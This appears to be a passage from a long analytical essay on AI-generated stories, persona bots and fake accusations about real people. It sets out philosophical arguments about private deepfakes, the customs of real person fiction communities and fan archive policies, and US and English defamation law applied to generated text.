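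Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins focus instead on how the material affects a person's relationships. In Kirkpatrick's summary, they hold that people have a right not to have their social identity tampered with, because they have an interest in controlling how they relate to others, and that distributing a deepfake violates this right. The argument extends easily to a persona bot that gives strangers a false idea of a professor, or to a fake confession in a group chat. But if the creator never shares the material, it doesn't affect the person's social identity. Story and Jenkins accept this consequence and say it is "not obvious" that someone who makes deepfake pornography and keeps it private does anything inherently wrong.

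Kirkpatrick argues that a deepfake wrongs its subject whether or not anyone watches it, and his argument is probably the strongest for that view. He starts from cases in which one person wrongs another without harming them. A trespasser who does no damage still wrongs the owner. Or suppose that A owes B £50 and B forges a cheque from A for that amount. B receives only what he was due, but he has made a decision that belonged to A. Kirkpatrick thinks a deepfake wrongs its subject in a similar way, because it uses her face or voice to create a performance she never authorised.

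An argument like this could easily prohibit too much, so Kirkpatrick distinguishes simulating someone from depicting them. He allows a hobbyist to paint a celebrity from a photograph, a cartoonist to draw a rude caricature of a politician, and someone to fantasise over a yearbook picture. In each case, the creator uses their own skill or imagination and does not process the subject's physical data.

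Generated text is hard to classify as either depiction or simulation. The hotel story uses Quell's name but not her face or voice, so it looks like depiction. But Kirkpatrick excuses the painter partly because the painter does the work, and a user who types one sentence does very little. A persona bot is closer to simulation, since it produces words as if the person it imitates were speaking. The Department of Justice's plea announcement, *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*, describes Florence's bots as mimicking conversation by text or voice. Kirkpatrick's argument would clearly cover a bot that copied the professor's own voice, but it is less clear whether it would cover one that used only her name and biography.

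Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, which is that making pornography of someone requires that person's consent, regardless of whether it harms them. An image can be "of" a person because it looks like them or because it derives from a photograph of them, and a deepfake usually meets both conditions. An accidental likeness is not enough. In an example Benn borrows from Hilary Putnam, an ant that happens to trace Churchill's face in sand has not depicted him.

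The user deliberately chose Quell as the subject of the story, and her name and job identify her at least as precisely as a blurry picture would. Benn also thinks her argument can cover wholly synthetic pornography that is meant to make a real person identifiable, which brings the argument close to covering text. "Fictions can wrong real people," she writes. But this version of the argument doesn't depend on the use of a machine. If the generated story needs Quell's consent, then so does the same story in a viewer's handwritten diary. Some people will accept that, but many will find it too strict.

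The best argument for the viewer compares the text to a diary. If he may imagine the scene in the hotel, it is hard to see how he wrongs Quell by writing it down in a notebook he burns the same evening. Having a model write it changes who picks the words, but that makes no difference to her. He has not used her photograph, misled anyone about her or changed how anyone treats her. Saying he has wronged her would give her authority over what other people may imagine on paper, which seems like a lot of authority for anyone to have.

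Kirkpatrick can reply that private video is different because it takes something from Quell, but this reply is much weaker for text. He also admits that the debate reaches an "intuition stalemate", and that his account is for people who already feel that private deepfakes are wrong. So the case against strictly private text seems weaker than the case against strictly private video, with persona bots somewhere in between. This judgement covers only whether Quell herself has a complaint. A person could still think the viewer's habit sad or degrading, or object to it because of how he treats women afterwards.

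In practice, text is rarely as private as these examples require. Öhman stipulates that nobody else will see the material, but a real file can end up in a cloud backup or be read by a flatmate. UpGuard found exposed role-play servers, which shows that people who run models themselves can leak what they write without noticing. Part of the risk falls on the person described, although the user is the one who enjoys the story. The user could remove most of that risk by changing that person's name and a few details, and fan communities have developed ways of keeping stories from reaching their subjects.

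Florence's phone contained one example of apparently private use. Federal agents found screenshots in which My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, strongly resembled the professor in one of her photographs. The court record does not include what he said to it. She would probably never have known about it without the search warrant, and learning of it would understandably disturb her, even if nobody else had ever spoken to the chatbot.

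## What can be learned from communities that write fiction about real people?

Fans have been publishing invented stories about celebrities for more than fifty years, nearly all written without AI, and lawsuits over them seem to be rare. The writers limit the harm by labeling the stories as fiction, trying to keep them from the people they describe, and mostly leaving private individuals alone. These customs would also suit stories from an unrestricted model, but they are enforced by other fans, and someone generating stories alone doesn't have to answer to them.

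### From fanzines to open archives

Fans call the genre real person fiction, or RPF. Its commercial precursors include Hollywood magazines of the 1930s and 1940s such as Photoplay, which mixed facts about film stars with gossip and thinly disguised "what if" scenarios, according to Fansplaining's *The RPF Question*. Balser's *Real Person Fanfiction and the Construction of the (Un)ethical Fan* traces the modern form to a 1968 story in a fan-made Star Trek magazine. The story moved the show's characters onto the set where the actors worked.

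Romantic and sexual stories about actors were much more contentious. In the mid-1990s, X-Files fans on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, welcomed stories about the show's characters with almost any kink, but rebuked anyone who paired the two lead actors. Some found the idea disgusting or disrespectful to the actors' marriages. Others worried about legal trouble, since studios and authors were already threatening people who wrote ordinary fan fiction.

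The taboo weakened around 2000, as fans began writing about boy bands and the cast of The Lord of the Rings. For years these writers still hid their work by putting passwords on their websites and removing them from search engines, as Lantagne (2016) describes in *When Real People Become Fictional*. The genre later became profitable. Anna Todd's *After*, which recast the singer Harry Styles as a college student, drew more than a billion views on the story site Wattpad, and a publisher paid six figures for it and changed the names. Balser reports that two of the ten most popular fandoms in 2023 on Archive of Our Own (AO3), a large nonprofit fan fiction site, were RPF.

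### The customs and how well they hold

Writers usually state that a story is invented. Balser studied fans of Taskmaster, a British comedy show whose presenters, Greg Davies and Alex Horne, act out a master-and-servant relationship on screen. AO3 had just under 1,500 Taskmaster stories, and almost all of their writers acknowledged that they were writing about stage personas. In a typical note, one writer called the story "100% made up". Balser focused on the most popular stories and those the presenters had mentioned, so less prominent writers may be less careful.

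Labelling a story as fiction doesn't guarantee that readers will treat it as fiction. Some fans insisted for years that Styles and his bandmate Louis Tomlinson were secretly a couple, although both denied it. Other fans harassed staff at the church where the actor Caitríona Balfe had married, hoping to prove that the marriage was fake. Fansplaining distinguishes these conspiracy theorists, whom fans call "tinhats", from people who write RPF. Tinhats mostly draw on interviews and video clips, so they are not good evidence that labelled stories mislead people, but they might take a realistic story as confirmation.

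Writers also try to keep stories from reaching their subjects. Fans call this keeping up the "fourth wall", after the imaginary wall between actors and their audience. Subjects sometimes break it themselves. In 2019 Horne found a sexual poem about himself and Davies on AO3, and the two sang it on his podcast. The poem's author added a note denying any involvement and saying they would never push such work on its subjects. About 5% of Taskmaster stories have a tag asking Horne not to read them, but he can still do so.

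Outsiders break the fourth wall between fans and the celebrities they write about with less consideration for either group. In 2012 the chat show host Graham Norton had Daniel Radcliffe read fan fiction about himself. Reed (2025), in *One of the Most Prolific Smut Writers on Tumblr*, examines reactions to a 2019 episode of the HBO drama Euphoria that animated an explicit story about Styles and Tomlinson. Tomlinson said on Twitter that nobody had contacted him and that he had not approved it.

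Some writers restrict access to their stories instead of relying on etiquette. AO3 lets them hide a story from anyone without an account. Many writers of ice hockey RPF began doing this after 2012, when the sports press discovered them and a player tweeted a link to a fan's guide to stories about him. Writers of stories about the podcast Pod Save America made all their work private after someone posted links in a forum that the producer's employees used. One novel-like story about the stars of Twilight circulated only as a Word document. Hiding a story on AO3 keeps out search engines and casual visitors, but any reader can still copy the text.

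Finally, writers mostly choose people who are already public figures. They do so partly for a practical reason, since RPF draws on interviews, performances and social media posts, and partly for an ethical one. A fan whom Lantagne quotes points out that RPF writers use details that celebrities chose to share and do not question ex-girlfriends or dig through the trash. This custom has become harder to apply as fans write about YouTubers and podcasters, whose work consists largely of appearing as themselves.

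People who write out of hostility often ignore all of this. *Real enough* (Cummings, 2025) describes sexually violent stories about the media critic Anita Sarkeesian that people sold through Amazon's Kindle store to vent anger at her feminist work. Jake Baker, a University of Michigan student, faced federal charges in 1995 after posting a violent story that named a classmate. Neither case came from an established RPF community. Cummings finds that RPF about politicians is often meant to humiliate them, whereas most fan writers express affection for their subjects.

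Nobody seems to have measured how often RPF writers in general follow these customs. Balser's evidence comes from one unusually good-humoured fandom, and Fansplaining's comes largely from a fan's own memories. But in both accounts, fans care a great deal about how other fans see them. Balser argues that disclaimers now serve more to show the writer's good character than to tell readers the stories are fiction, which they already know. If so, a person with no fellow fans to impress has much less reason to write a disclaimer.

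### What the archives allow

AO3 permits RPF. Under its *Content Policy*, in force since November 2024, writing RPF is never harassment in itself, even if the subject suffers or dies in the story. Deliberately putting the story in front of its subject may be harassment, for example if the writer uses the site's gift feature to dedicate it to them. In this respect the policy makes a rule of the "fourth wall", the custom of keeping RPF away from the people it depicts.

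The policy treats personal information similarly. Users may not post accurate, non-public information about someone, such as a home address or phone number. But because RPF is fiction, AO3 does not ordinarily count the full names, birth dates or home cities it contains as personal data. Nor does AO3 treat clearly marked fiction as impersonation. AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) adds that RPF may be explicit or unflattering, and may be about minors or people who are not well known. AO3 therefore does not require users to follow the custom of avoiding private individuals.

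AO3 would therefore probably allow the hotel story about Marta Quell, the invented weather presenter, if it had the right tags. The fake news report of her taking a bribe would not qualify as a fanwork unless its author turned it into a story and labelled it. AO3 would have clear grounds to remove the professor's address if someone like James Florence put it in a story. But AO3 doesn't check works before they appear, so someone would have to report it first.

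FanFiction.Net, another large archive, took the opposite approach and banned stories about living celebrities such as actors and musicians. *Real Person Fiction*, an essay in a Georgetown University journal, says the site removed its RPF in 2008, but other accounts put this in the early 2000s. The essay cites the site's content guidelines, so 2008 may only be the date of the version it used. People kept writing RPF despite the ban and posted it on LiveJournal, Wattpad and later AO3. A ban can still spare a site's moderators from judging whether each story is acceptable.

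AO3 treats AI-written stories about real people roughly the same as human-written ones. In May 2023 the Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit that runs the site, said that its terms did not prohibit works made wholly or partly with AI tools, provided they were fanworks. The 2024 policy has no separate rule for AI-written text. Its spam rule covers repeated posts that are identical or nearly identical, so it might not apply to someone who uploads a thousand different generated stories about the same singer.

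### Why subjects rarely sue

Lantagne argues that most legal claims against online stories about celebrities would fail under US law. This probably helps explain why celebrities seldom sue, although she does not count lawsuits. Celebrities also have practical reasons not to sue, because most fan writers have little money to pay damages and a lawsuit would publicize the story. One case Lantagne cites, over an erotic e-book about the American football player Rob Gronkowski, was brought by a couple whose photograph was on the cover.

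Lantagne's argument depends on what she calls aggressive fictionality. A film such as *The Social Network* is presented as broadly true, though some of its scenes are invented. An RPF story about the same people might have Mark Zuckerberg fighting zombies. She thinks the zombie story is legally safer because nobody will mistake it for fact, and she tests this against several kinds of law.

Copyright does not help a celebrity who appears in such fiction, because nobody can own the facts of their own life. A trademark claim generally requires confusion about who made or endorsed something. Some readers might wrongly believe a story in which Taylor Swift dates Lady Gaga, but they would not think that Swift had published it. Privacy claims are difficult because the writer has used only public facts and made up the rest.

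A celebrity who sued over the made-up parts would have to show that readers could reasonably take them as fact. Lantagne's main example is a beauty pageant contestant who sued Penthouse over a story about a character resembling her. An appeals court rejected the claim because the character's sexual feats were physically impossible. However, courts have sometimes held novelists liable for more believable characters.

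The right of publicity is the broadest threat, but Lantagne thinks RPF usually survives it too. California courts ask whether a work transforms the celebrity into something new. DC Comics won a case about half-worm villains based on the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. The band No Doubt prevailed in court against Activision, whose video game showed the band performing rock songs, as it does in real life. By this test, a story that reimagines a singer as a coffee shop worker is safer than one that shows the singer performing.

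Lantagne's reasoning also suggests that a celebrity could successfully sue a writer who presents a falsehood about them as true, closely copies their real performance, or deceptively uses their name to sell something. In a case brought by Clint Eastwood, a California court held that deliberately inventing things about a celebrity is actionable when the publisher presents them as true.

Her argument is weaker for realistic stories, which are common. Fansplaining describes stories that imagine what actors do after a day's filming. The Quell story is also realistic, because people do get snowed in at hotels. Readers rely on a label to know that such a story is invented, and Lantagne herself doubts how well disclaimers work. Her conclusions also cover only celebrities. She notes that private individuals have better access to privacy claims and do not have to accept the public comment that comes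 with fame.

### When fans and the public objected

Two disputes in Asia over stories that people had written and posted online show that objections can lead to different results when there is a website to complain about.

In February 2020, fans of the Chinese actor Xiao Zhan objected to *Falling*, a story on AO3 that portrayed him as a cross-dressing sex worker and paired him with a character based on his co-star Wang Yibo. They organised on the social network Weibo to report the story, its author and the sites involved to the authorities. On 29 February AO3 became inaccessible in mainland China. The government did not explain the block, and new rules on online content took effect the next day, so the complaints may have been only part of the cause.

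Fan fiction readers who had lost access to AO3 then boycotted brands that Xiao advertised, and his studio apologised for the disturbance. Xiao had not publicly asked anyone to report the story. His fans were trying to protect his reputation, but they drew far more attention to *Falling* than it would otherwise have had, and Chinese readers lost access to an archive of mostly unrelated work. Cummings notes that mainstream idol fans in China have organised against RPF more generally.

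The South Korean dispute began in January 2021, when a petition on the presidential office's website called for punishing people who made and circulated sexual stories about male K-pop singers. The petition stressed that some of the singers were minors. Within days it passed 200,000 signatures, the number needed for an official reply. Ha Tae-keung, an opposition lawmaker, asked the police to investigate people who produced and distributed such material. Another petition that week demanded tougher punishment for deepfake pornography of female celebrities. Some defenders of the stories saw the first petition as an attempt to distract from crimes against women.

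Neither the singers nor the actors led the complaints, so the disputes are better evidence of public anger than of harm to the subjects. They also show how much objectors rely on having something to report. Xiao's fans could find the story, link to it and name the site that hosted it. They would have had nothing to complain about if its author had generated it on a laptop and kept it there. Had the author pasted it into private group chats instead, fans might have heard of it but would have had no site to report.

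### How far the comparison holds

The obvious difference between RPF and generated stories is scale. Taskmaster fans took years to write fewer than 1,500 stories, and an unrestricted model could produce as many in a few days. If people posted them to an archive, its volunteers would have to deal with the complaints. AO3 says over 15% of the complaints it receives each year are about offensive material that its rules allow, and large numbers of generated stories would probably lead to more of these complaints.

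Someone who spends a month writing a story usually wants readers, and to get them has to join a community and learn what it tolerates. Someone who types a sentence into a model can get a story without meeting anyone. But the effort of writing does not reliably prevent malicious stories, as the ones about Sarkeesian show.

RPF readers also know they are reading fiction. Balser quotes a Beatles fan who warned outsiders away from a sexual novel about the band and said of its intended readers, "we all understand the game rules of the art form". Most generated stories presumably have one reader at first, which is safer for the subject than even a locked archive, as long as the story stays private. If it gets out, it may lose its label and reach people who don't know it is fiction.

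The comparison fits persona bots less well than it fits stories. A story is finished when its author posts it, and readers can see where it begins and ends. A bot answers as the person, adapts to each user, and can make up claims that its creator never read. Some fans of the K-pop group BTS distinguish the "AO3" versions of the singers from the singers themselves, which is harder in a conversation where the character says "I". Lantagne's legal argument is also weaker for bots, because one that imitates a celebrity's normal way of talking is closer to the No Doubt video game than to the zombie story. The popular Character.AI bot that portrays a K-pop singer as a chief executive has more in common with traditional RPF.

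The comparison is weakest for private individuals. RPF writers defend their work by saying that they write about a public persona, which the celebrity has created and offered to an audience. A colleague or an ex-girlfriend has no such persona. Any details beyond her name have to come from the user's knowledge of her or from invention, and the more accurate they are, the more the text resembles the gossip and surveillance that fans say they avoid. An RPF community would probably have little interest in a story about someone nobody else there has heard of, but a model will write about her as readily as about Harry Styles.

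There is also no community to enforce the customs. The X-Files fans could rebuke someone who broke the taboo because they saw the story. This pressure has weakened as fans moved from small, moderated groups to large open platforms, according to Fansplaining. Someone using an unrestricted model on a private machine doesn't face it at all and has only their own conscience to restrain them. That may be enough for many people, including RPF writers who start to use AI and bring their habits with them.

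### Are generated stories just more RPF?

One could argue that a generated story is just another piece of real person fiction (RPF). If a fan may post a labelled romance about Harry Styles, Styles seems to have no new complaint when a model writes one, since the words could be identical. AO3's rules do not distinguish between the two, and Lantagne warns against making a story's protection depend on who wrote it. That warning seems easy to extend to the tools the author used.

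A common reply is that sharing a story changes the ethics. nss G-Club, an online culture magazine, argues that publishing a story turns it from a private fantasy into a shared representation of someone, and that its author is responsible for it. This is a fair point about publication, but it does not distinguish generated stories from those people write themselves, since either kind can be shared or kept private.

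A better reply is that people who defend RPF rarely defend the text alone. They point out that the subject is a public figure, that readers know the story is invented, and that nobody sends it to the subject. A generated romance about Styles can meet all three conditions if its author tags it and posts it in the usual place, and it is then ordinary RPF. Generated sexual stories about a co-worker fail the first condition even if they are carefully labeled. The news report of Quell's bribe fails the second, because it only works if readers believe it. Florence's bots of the professor failed all three.

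The comparison therefore applies to some, and possibly much, of what people do with these models, given how popular celebrity bots are on Character.AI. It offers little reassurance to private people. A considerate user can still follow the fans' example by writing "fiction" at the top of the file, so that any copy includes the label. RPF writers have a reason to keep the real name because other fans search for it, but someone writing only for himself could change it and lose very little.

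## When is a generated story or accusation defamatory?

Under US law, a generated text can defame someone if it says something false about them that readers could reasonably take as fact and that would make those who believed it think worse of the person. Readers must also be able to tell who the text is about, at least one person other than the subject must receive it, and whoever spread it must be at fault. Labeling the text fiction makes a successful claim less likely but doesn't rule one out.

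The main cases concern magazines, newspapers, a novel and a television series, all written without a language model. The courts looked at the text and how readers would understand it, so their tests should apply well to text that someone generates with an unrestricted model and then posts. The tests apply less well to a model's own mistakes, because fault depends on what a person knew or should have checked.

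### Identification, publication and fault

Readers must be able to connect the text to the person who sues. California courts ask whether a reasonable person would understand that a character was "in actual fact, the plaintiff acting as described", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Screenwriter SLAPPs Down Libel-in-Fiction Claim* (2015). New York's test is stricter, requiring that someone who knows the plaintiff be able to link her to the character without difficulty. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes a case in which a judge applied this test and dismissed a suit by a Harlem library worker, who said that people recognised her in a minor character in a Joe Klein novel.

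Even a similar name may not be enough to identify a real person in a story. In *Middlebrooks v. Curtis Publishing Company* (1969), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Larry Esco Middlebrooks, who had sued over a character in a comic magazine story. The character differed from him in age and job, and the magazine had labelled the story fiction and illustrated it with cartoons. Identification is usually easy to prove with generated text, because the user types the real name and often adds true details.

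In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a case about a novel, the California Court of Appeal held that telling one person other than the subject counts as publication. But who that person is can affect the damages. The court approved a reduction because one woman whom the novelist had told already knew what had really happened.

Public officials and public figures have to prove actual malice, which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term doesn't refer to hatred. Private people usually have to prove only negligence, a lack of ordinary care.

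A complaint can put a previously blameless publisher at fault. In the Bindrim case, the author of the novel had assured Doubleday, its publisher, that her characters were invented, and an editor who knew libel law had read the manuscript. The court found no actual malice in the hardback's publication. But it upheld a finding of actual malice for the paperback, because Doubleday sold the rights after a lawyer had written to say who the character was. The activist Robby Starbuck relied on similar warnings when he sued Meta and Google over chatbot answers.

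### Why some accusations need no proof of loss

A plaintiff suing over a false statement must sometimes prove a specific financial loss, which lawyers call special damage. The plaintiff need not prove a loss if the statement has what California law calls a "natural tendency to injure", a phrase quoted in the law firm Proskauer's *Motions Denied*. Accusations of crime, professional dishonesty and sexual misconduct usually meet this test, and many states call them defamatory per se.

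This is because such accusations predictably damage a reputation, but the victim can seldom prove how. An employer who reads that an applicant stole at her last job will probably not call her back. If she had to produce a witness to show why she wasn't hired, she would often lose a good case.

The rule can apply to fiction too. In Smith v. Stewart, a woman sued over a novel in which she recognised herself. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2008), the Georgia appeals court held that passages about alcohol abuse and sexual promiscuity were defamatory per se, so she did not need evidence of special damage.

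The US Constitution limits this rule. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Supreme Court held that a private person who proves only negligence must also prove actual injury, which can include humiliation and mental suffering. The Court later relaxed this requirement for statements on purely private matters. The limit is unlikely to help someone who has a model invent a crime and then posts it as news, because knowingly publishing a false story meets the legal definition of actual malice.

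### Stories nobody could believe

Lantagne's example of the beauty pageant contestant who lost to Penthouse is Pring v. Penthouse (1982). The magazine had published a comic story in which a Miss Wyoming's sexual acts made men levitate, and a jury found that the story was about the real Miss Wyoming. The appeals court overturned the verdict. It said the test was whether readers could reasonably understand the disputed passages as describing real facts or events, regardless of what the magazine called the story. Since nobody could believe in the levitation, the court decided the question itself instead of sending it back to a jury.

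One judge dissented. He agreed that the levitation was fantasy but pointed out that the sexual act was possible, and he thought a publisher should not escape liability by surrounding an accusation with impossible details. This worry is reasonable for generated sexual stories too, because someone reading a story about a colleague can dismiss the impossible parts and still wonder whether the affair in it happened.

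The Supreme Court gave even more protection to an absurd text in Hustler v. Falwell (1988). Hustler had printed a fake liqueur advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken incest with his mother. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, small print at the bottom read "ad parody — not to be taken seriously". The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the advertisement as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress.

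The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that award without dissent. It held that public figures and officials can't recover for emotional distress over such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell argued that the parody was outrageous, but the Court thought an outrageousness standard would let jurors award damages according to their own tastes. A wildly implausible sexual story about a senator is therefore probably safe from a defamation claim, however cruel it is. Because the ruling concerned public figures, a private woman faces fewer obstacles in suing for emotional distress if someone writes such a story to hurt her.

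### Realistic fiction

The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell attended a nude group therapy weekend run by the psychologist Paul Bindrim. She had signed an agreement not to write about it. Her novel *Touching* portrayed a therapist, Simon Herford, who ran similar sessions. Herford was a fat psychiatrist with long white hair, while Bindrim had short hair and no beard. But Bindrim had taped the weekend, and the recordings closely matched parts of the book. In other parts, Herford bullied his patients in crude language that Bindrim had not used.

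The California Court of Appeal upheld the jury's verdict for Bindrim and set the damages at $50,000, plus $25,000 in punitive damages against Doubleday. Three witnesses had recognised him in the book. The court held that calling the book a novel did not protect it, and that the jury could decide whether readers who recognised Bindrim would take the crude scenes as invention or as a report of how he behaved.

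The dissenting judge objected that Bindrim was using the similarities to show that Herford was him and the differences to show that the portrayal was false. By that reasoning, almost any novelist who bases an unpleasant character on a real person and changes some of the facts is at risk of liability. Realistic generated stories often combine fact and invention in the same way, since the user supplies a real name, job and home town and the model makes up the rest. This makes *Bindrim* the most worrying of these cases for someone who posts such a story.

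### Opinion and mock news

Having the model write "I think he's a thief" instead of "He's a thief" seldom keeps the accusation from being defamatory. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), an Ohio newspaper columnist had implied that Michael Milkovich, a high school wrestling coach, lied under oath. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to exempt everything that a writer calls opinion. It explained that "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" still implies facts about Jones, and that someone could check the perjury accusation by comparing Milkovich's testimony with other evidence. The Court kept the protection for exaggeration and insults that nobody would take literally. It sent the case back without deciding whether the newspaper was liable.

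Mock news is harder to judge, because it is supposed to look real at first. In 1999 a Texas judge, Darlene Whitten, ordered a 13-year-old detained over a violent Halloween story he had written for school. The Dallas Observer responded with a fake article in which she jailed a six-year-old for a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. The article was not labeled as satire, appeared under the heading "News" and included invented quotations from Whitten and the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks. Some readers believed it, and both officials sued.

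In *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004), the Supreme Court of Texas ruled for the newspaper. It adopted the Pring test and assumed a careful reader who finishes the article. That reader would notice the ankle shackles, the child's views on Salinger, and a religious group whose initials spelled GOOF. The reader would also know about the real case and the newspaper's habit of printing satire. Because some readers will always be fooled, the court didn't think it mattered that some had been fooled by this article.

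A generated news item about a neighbour's arrest usually contains no such clues, and readers have no well-known controversy to recognise. The Texas decision would be little help to someone who posts the item and later calls it satire.

### Where the cases conflict

The courts disagree most about fault. The Bindrim court found actual malice partly because Mitchell had attended the sessions and so knew her version was false. By that reasoning, everyone who writes fiction about a public figure acts with actual malice, because they all know it is false. The Supreme Court of Texas rejected this reasoning and asked whether the publisher knew, or recklessly disregarded whether, readers could reasonably take the article as fact. It noted that Hustler had also known its advertisement was false and still won. The Texas approach is probably the better guide for parody of public figures, since the Falwell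 decision came nine years after Bindrim.

If someone generates a story about a politician and is sued, the plaintiff can prove fault under the Bindrim approach by pointing to the prompt. Under the Texas approach, efforts to make the fiction obvious and a quick correction both count in the author's favour.

Courts also differ on whether a judge or a jury should decide how readers would understand a text. In Pring and Isaacks, the judges decided how a sensible reader would understand the text. In Bindrim, the jury decided after hearing from people who knew the plaintiff. A realistic story is more likely to reach a jury under the Bindrim approach, and even a defendant who wins may have to pay for a trial.

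Similar disagreements arise when fiction mentions a real person in passing. The law journal article *You Can't Be Serious* discusses a line in the film *American Hustle* in which a character credits the writer Paul Brodeur with a dubious claim about microwave ovens. A California appeals court held that the line could not reasonably be defamatory. But Netflix failed to get an early dismissal when the chess grandmaster Nona Gaprindashvili sued over a line in *The Queen's Gambit* suggesting that she had never played against men. One difference is that a scatterbrained character spoke the line about Brodeur, while the line about Gaprindashvili came from a chess commentator, whom viewers have more reason to believe.

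Using a real name in a serious drama doesn't always lead to liability either. In a D.C. Circuit (2021) case, the plaintiff said the play *Kleptocracy* portrayed her as a prostitute and a murderer. The trial judge dismissed her claims for emotional distress and false light (a privacy claim similar to defamation) because audiences could not reasonably take the portrayal as fact, and the appeals court agreed.

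### "This is a true story"

Fiona Harvey's lawsuit against Netflix may clarify how far a drama can change the facts about a real person. Harvey says she inspired the character Martha in the 2024 series *Baby Reindeer*. The series changed her name, but viewers soon found her online. Martha is a twice-convicted stalker who goes to prison for five years. Harvey has reportedly never been convicted of stalking, and Netflix executives conceded that the real woman had been subject to a court order instead, according to The A.V. Club's *Netflix still trying, failing to make its Baby Reindeer lawsuit go away*.

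In September 2024, Judge Gary Klausner allowed Harvey's defamation claim to proceed. He gave weight to the words "This is a true story" at the start of the series. The creator's earlier stage play had been described only as "based on" a true story. Klausner called Harvey's alleged conduct reprehensible but thought the series accused her of worse. As quoted by The Advocate, he saw "a major difference between stalking and being convicted of stalking". He dismissed her claims for negligence, violation of her publicity rights and punitive damages.

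Netflix appealed, and the case stopped in October 2024 (court docket on PacerMonitor, 2024). Two years later the appeals court said it lacked jurisdiction, probably because it had ruled in October 2025 that defendants can no longer immediately appeal this kind of decision (summarised by Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025). Harvey filed a longer complaint in November 2026, according to Patton's *‘Baby Reindeer’ Defamation Suit Reopens After Martha Inspiration Amends Complaint* (2026). Law360's *Netflix Faces Revamped 'Baby Reindeer' Defamation Suit* reports that the complaint alleges Netflix knew the story was fictional and presented it as true. A jury trial is due in May 2027, according to C21Media's *US judge sets May trial date for $150m Baby Reindeer defamation case*, so no court has yet decided whether the series defamed her.

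The 2024 ruling is already a warning to people who generate stories about someone they dislike. A real grievance doesn't protect them if they exaggerate it. If an ex-partner did send forty unwanted messages, a generated claim that he also has a criminal record is still false.

### What labels and warnings achieve

A fiction label mainly makes it harder to argue that readers would take a story as fact. It is also evidence that the author tried not to mislead anyone. It does little to stop readers from identifying the person, since the name is still in the story. The Texas court called a disclaimer one of many signals that a reasonable reader may consider.

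A "fiction" label is weakest when everything else suggests that the story is true. A plausible story full of accurate details about a teacher may lead colleagues to suspect that the author is using fiction to reveal something real. The same happens if someone emails the labeled story to the teacher's employer and adds that it might be worth looking into. If a reader removes the label and passes the story on as news, that reader has published a new accusation and is a more obvious person to sue than the original author.

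An accuracy warning, such as a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, tells users that an answer may be wrong, but the answer is still supposed to be factual. Milkovich suggests that such a general qualification should not excuse a specific accusation of crime. But a user who has seen the warning has less reason to believe the answer, and a Georgia judge gave such warnings weight when she ruled for OpenAI in Walters v. OpenAI. A warning is likely to help most when the user can easily check the claim, and least when the answer includes a convincing date, court and case number.

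### One accusation in four settings

Suppose a model generates the false claim that Owen Tarrick, an invented chemistry teacher at a named American school, stole $9,000 from the fund for a class trip. Courts disagree about whether teachers at state-run schools are public officials, so suppose also that his school is private and that he has to prove only negligence.

| Element | Labelled story on a fiction site | Unlabelled forum post | Chatbot's answer to a parent | Private chat |
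|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Yes, by name and school | Yes | Yes | Yes, if anyone else saw it |
| False statement of fact | Doubtful | Yes | Probably, despite a warning | False, but the only reader knows that |
| Publication | Yes, once someone reads it | Yes | A parent reads it, but who published it is disputed | No |
| Fault | Weak if the label is clear | Clear, since the poster invented it | Depends on what the operator knew or should have done | Irrelevant without publication |
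| Damage | Presumed only if readers could take it as fact | Presumed | Often presumed, but small if the parent disbelieves it | None |

Whether the labelled story is defamatory depends on its details. The author is protected under Pring if Tarrick opens the safe with the help of a talking otter. But if the story accurately describes his classroom, his car and last year's trip, a court that follows Bindrim might let a jury decide.

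Tarrick's claim over the forum post is strong. The poster knew that the theft never happened, so Tarrick could prove actual malice even if a court treated him as a public official. The post accuses him of a crime, and one that would also make him unfit to handle school money, so he does not have to prove a specific loss, such as a parent withdrawing a child because of the post. His claim is the same whether the poster wrote the text or had an unrestricted model write it. Tarrick's main difficulty would be identifying the poster.

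In the third setting, a parent asks whether Tarrick has ever been in trouble and the model invents the theft. If a company runs the chatbot, a court can examine what the company knew and how careful it was. If the parent runs an open model at home, she is the only person involved, and she neither intended nor knew of any falsehood. Tarrick would have little chance of suing her successfully unless she repeated the accusation. If she told other parents without checking it, she could be liable for negligence.

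In the private chat, a user asks an unrestricted model to write the accusation, reads it and deletes it. Typing something into a program does not communicate it to another person, so there is no publication and no defamation, however vicious the text. The same is true if the user sends it only to Tarrick, although other laws may apply. Emailing it to the head teacher would be publication. On a hosted service, an employee might read the chat, and Tarrick could try to argue that this was publication too. That would be an unusual claim, and an employee who can see the user's instruction to invent a theft has little reason to believe the accusation.

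### How English law differs

English law is generally easier on claimants, but under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. In Lachaux v Independent Print (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that judges must look at the statement's actual effect as well as the meaning of its words. They can infer serious harm from how grave the accusation was, how many people read it and who those readers were.

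Tarrick could therefore find it harder to sue in England over a forum post that only three strangers in another country read. A US court might presume damage because the post accuses him of theft, but an English court would ask whether it had actually harmed his reputation. A single email to his head teacher could meet the English threshold, because the head teacher can end his career. A claim over text that was never shared would fail in England too, since English law also requires publication to someone else.

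Once a claimant has shown serious harm, most of the other rules are less favourable to the defendant than in the US. The defendant has to prove that the statement was true. Public figures do not have to prove actual malice, though a defendant can argue that they reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. Traditionally, a defendant can be liable without being at fault. In Hulton v Jones (1910), a newspaper invented a churchwarden called Artemus Jones and described him with a woman who was not his wife. A real barrister of that name won damages, although the writer said he had never heard of him. A user who asks a model for a realistic scandal and posts it could be liable in the same way if the model picks a real person's name. English law now lets someone who made such a mistake offer a correction and compensation.

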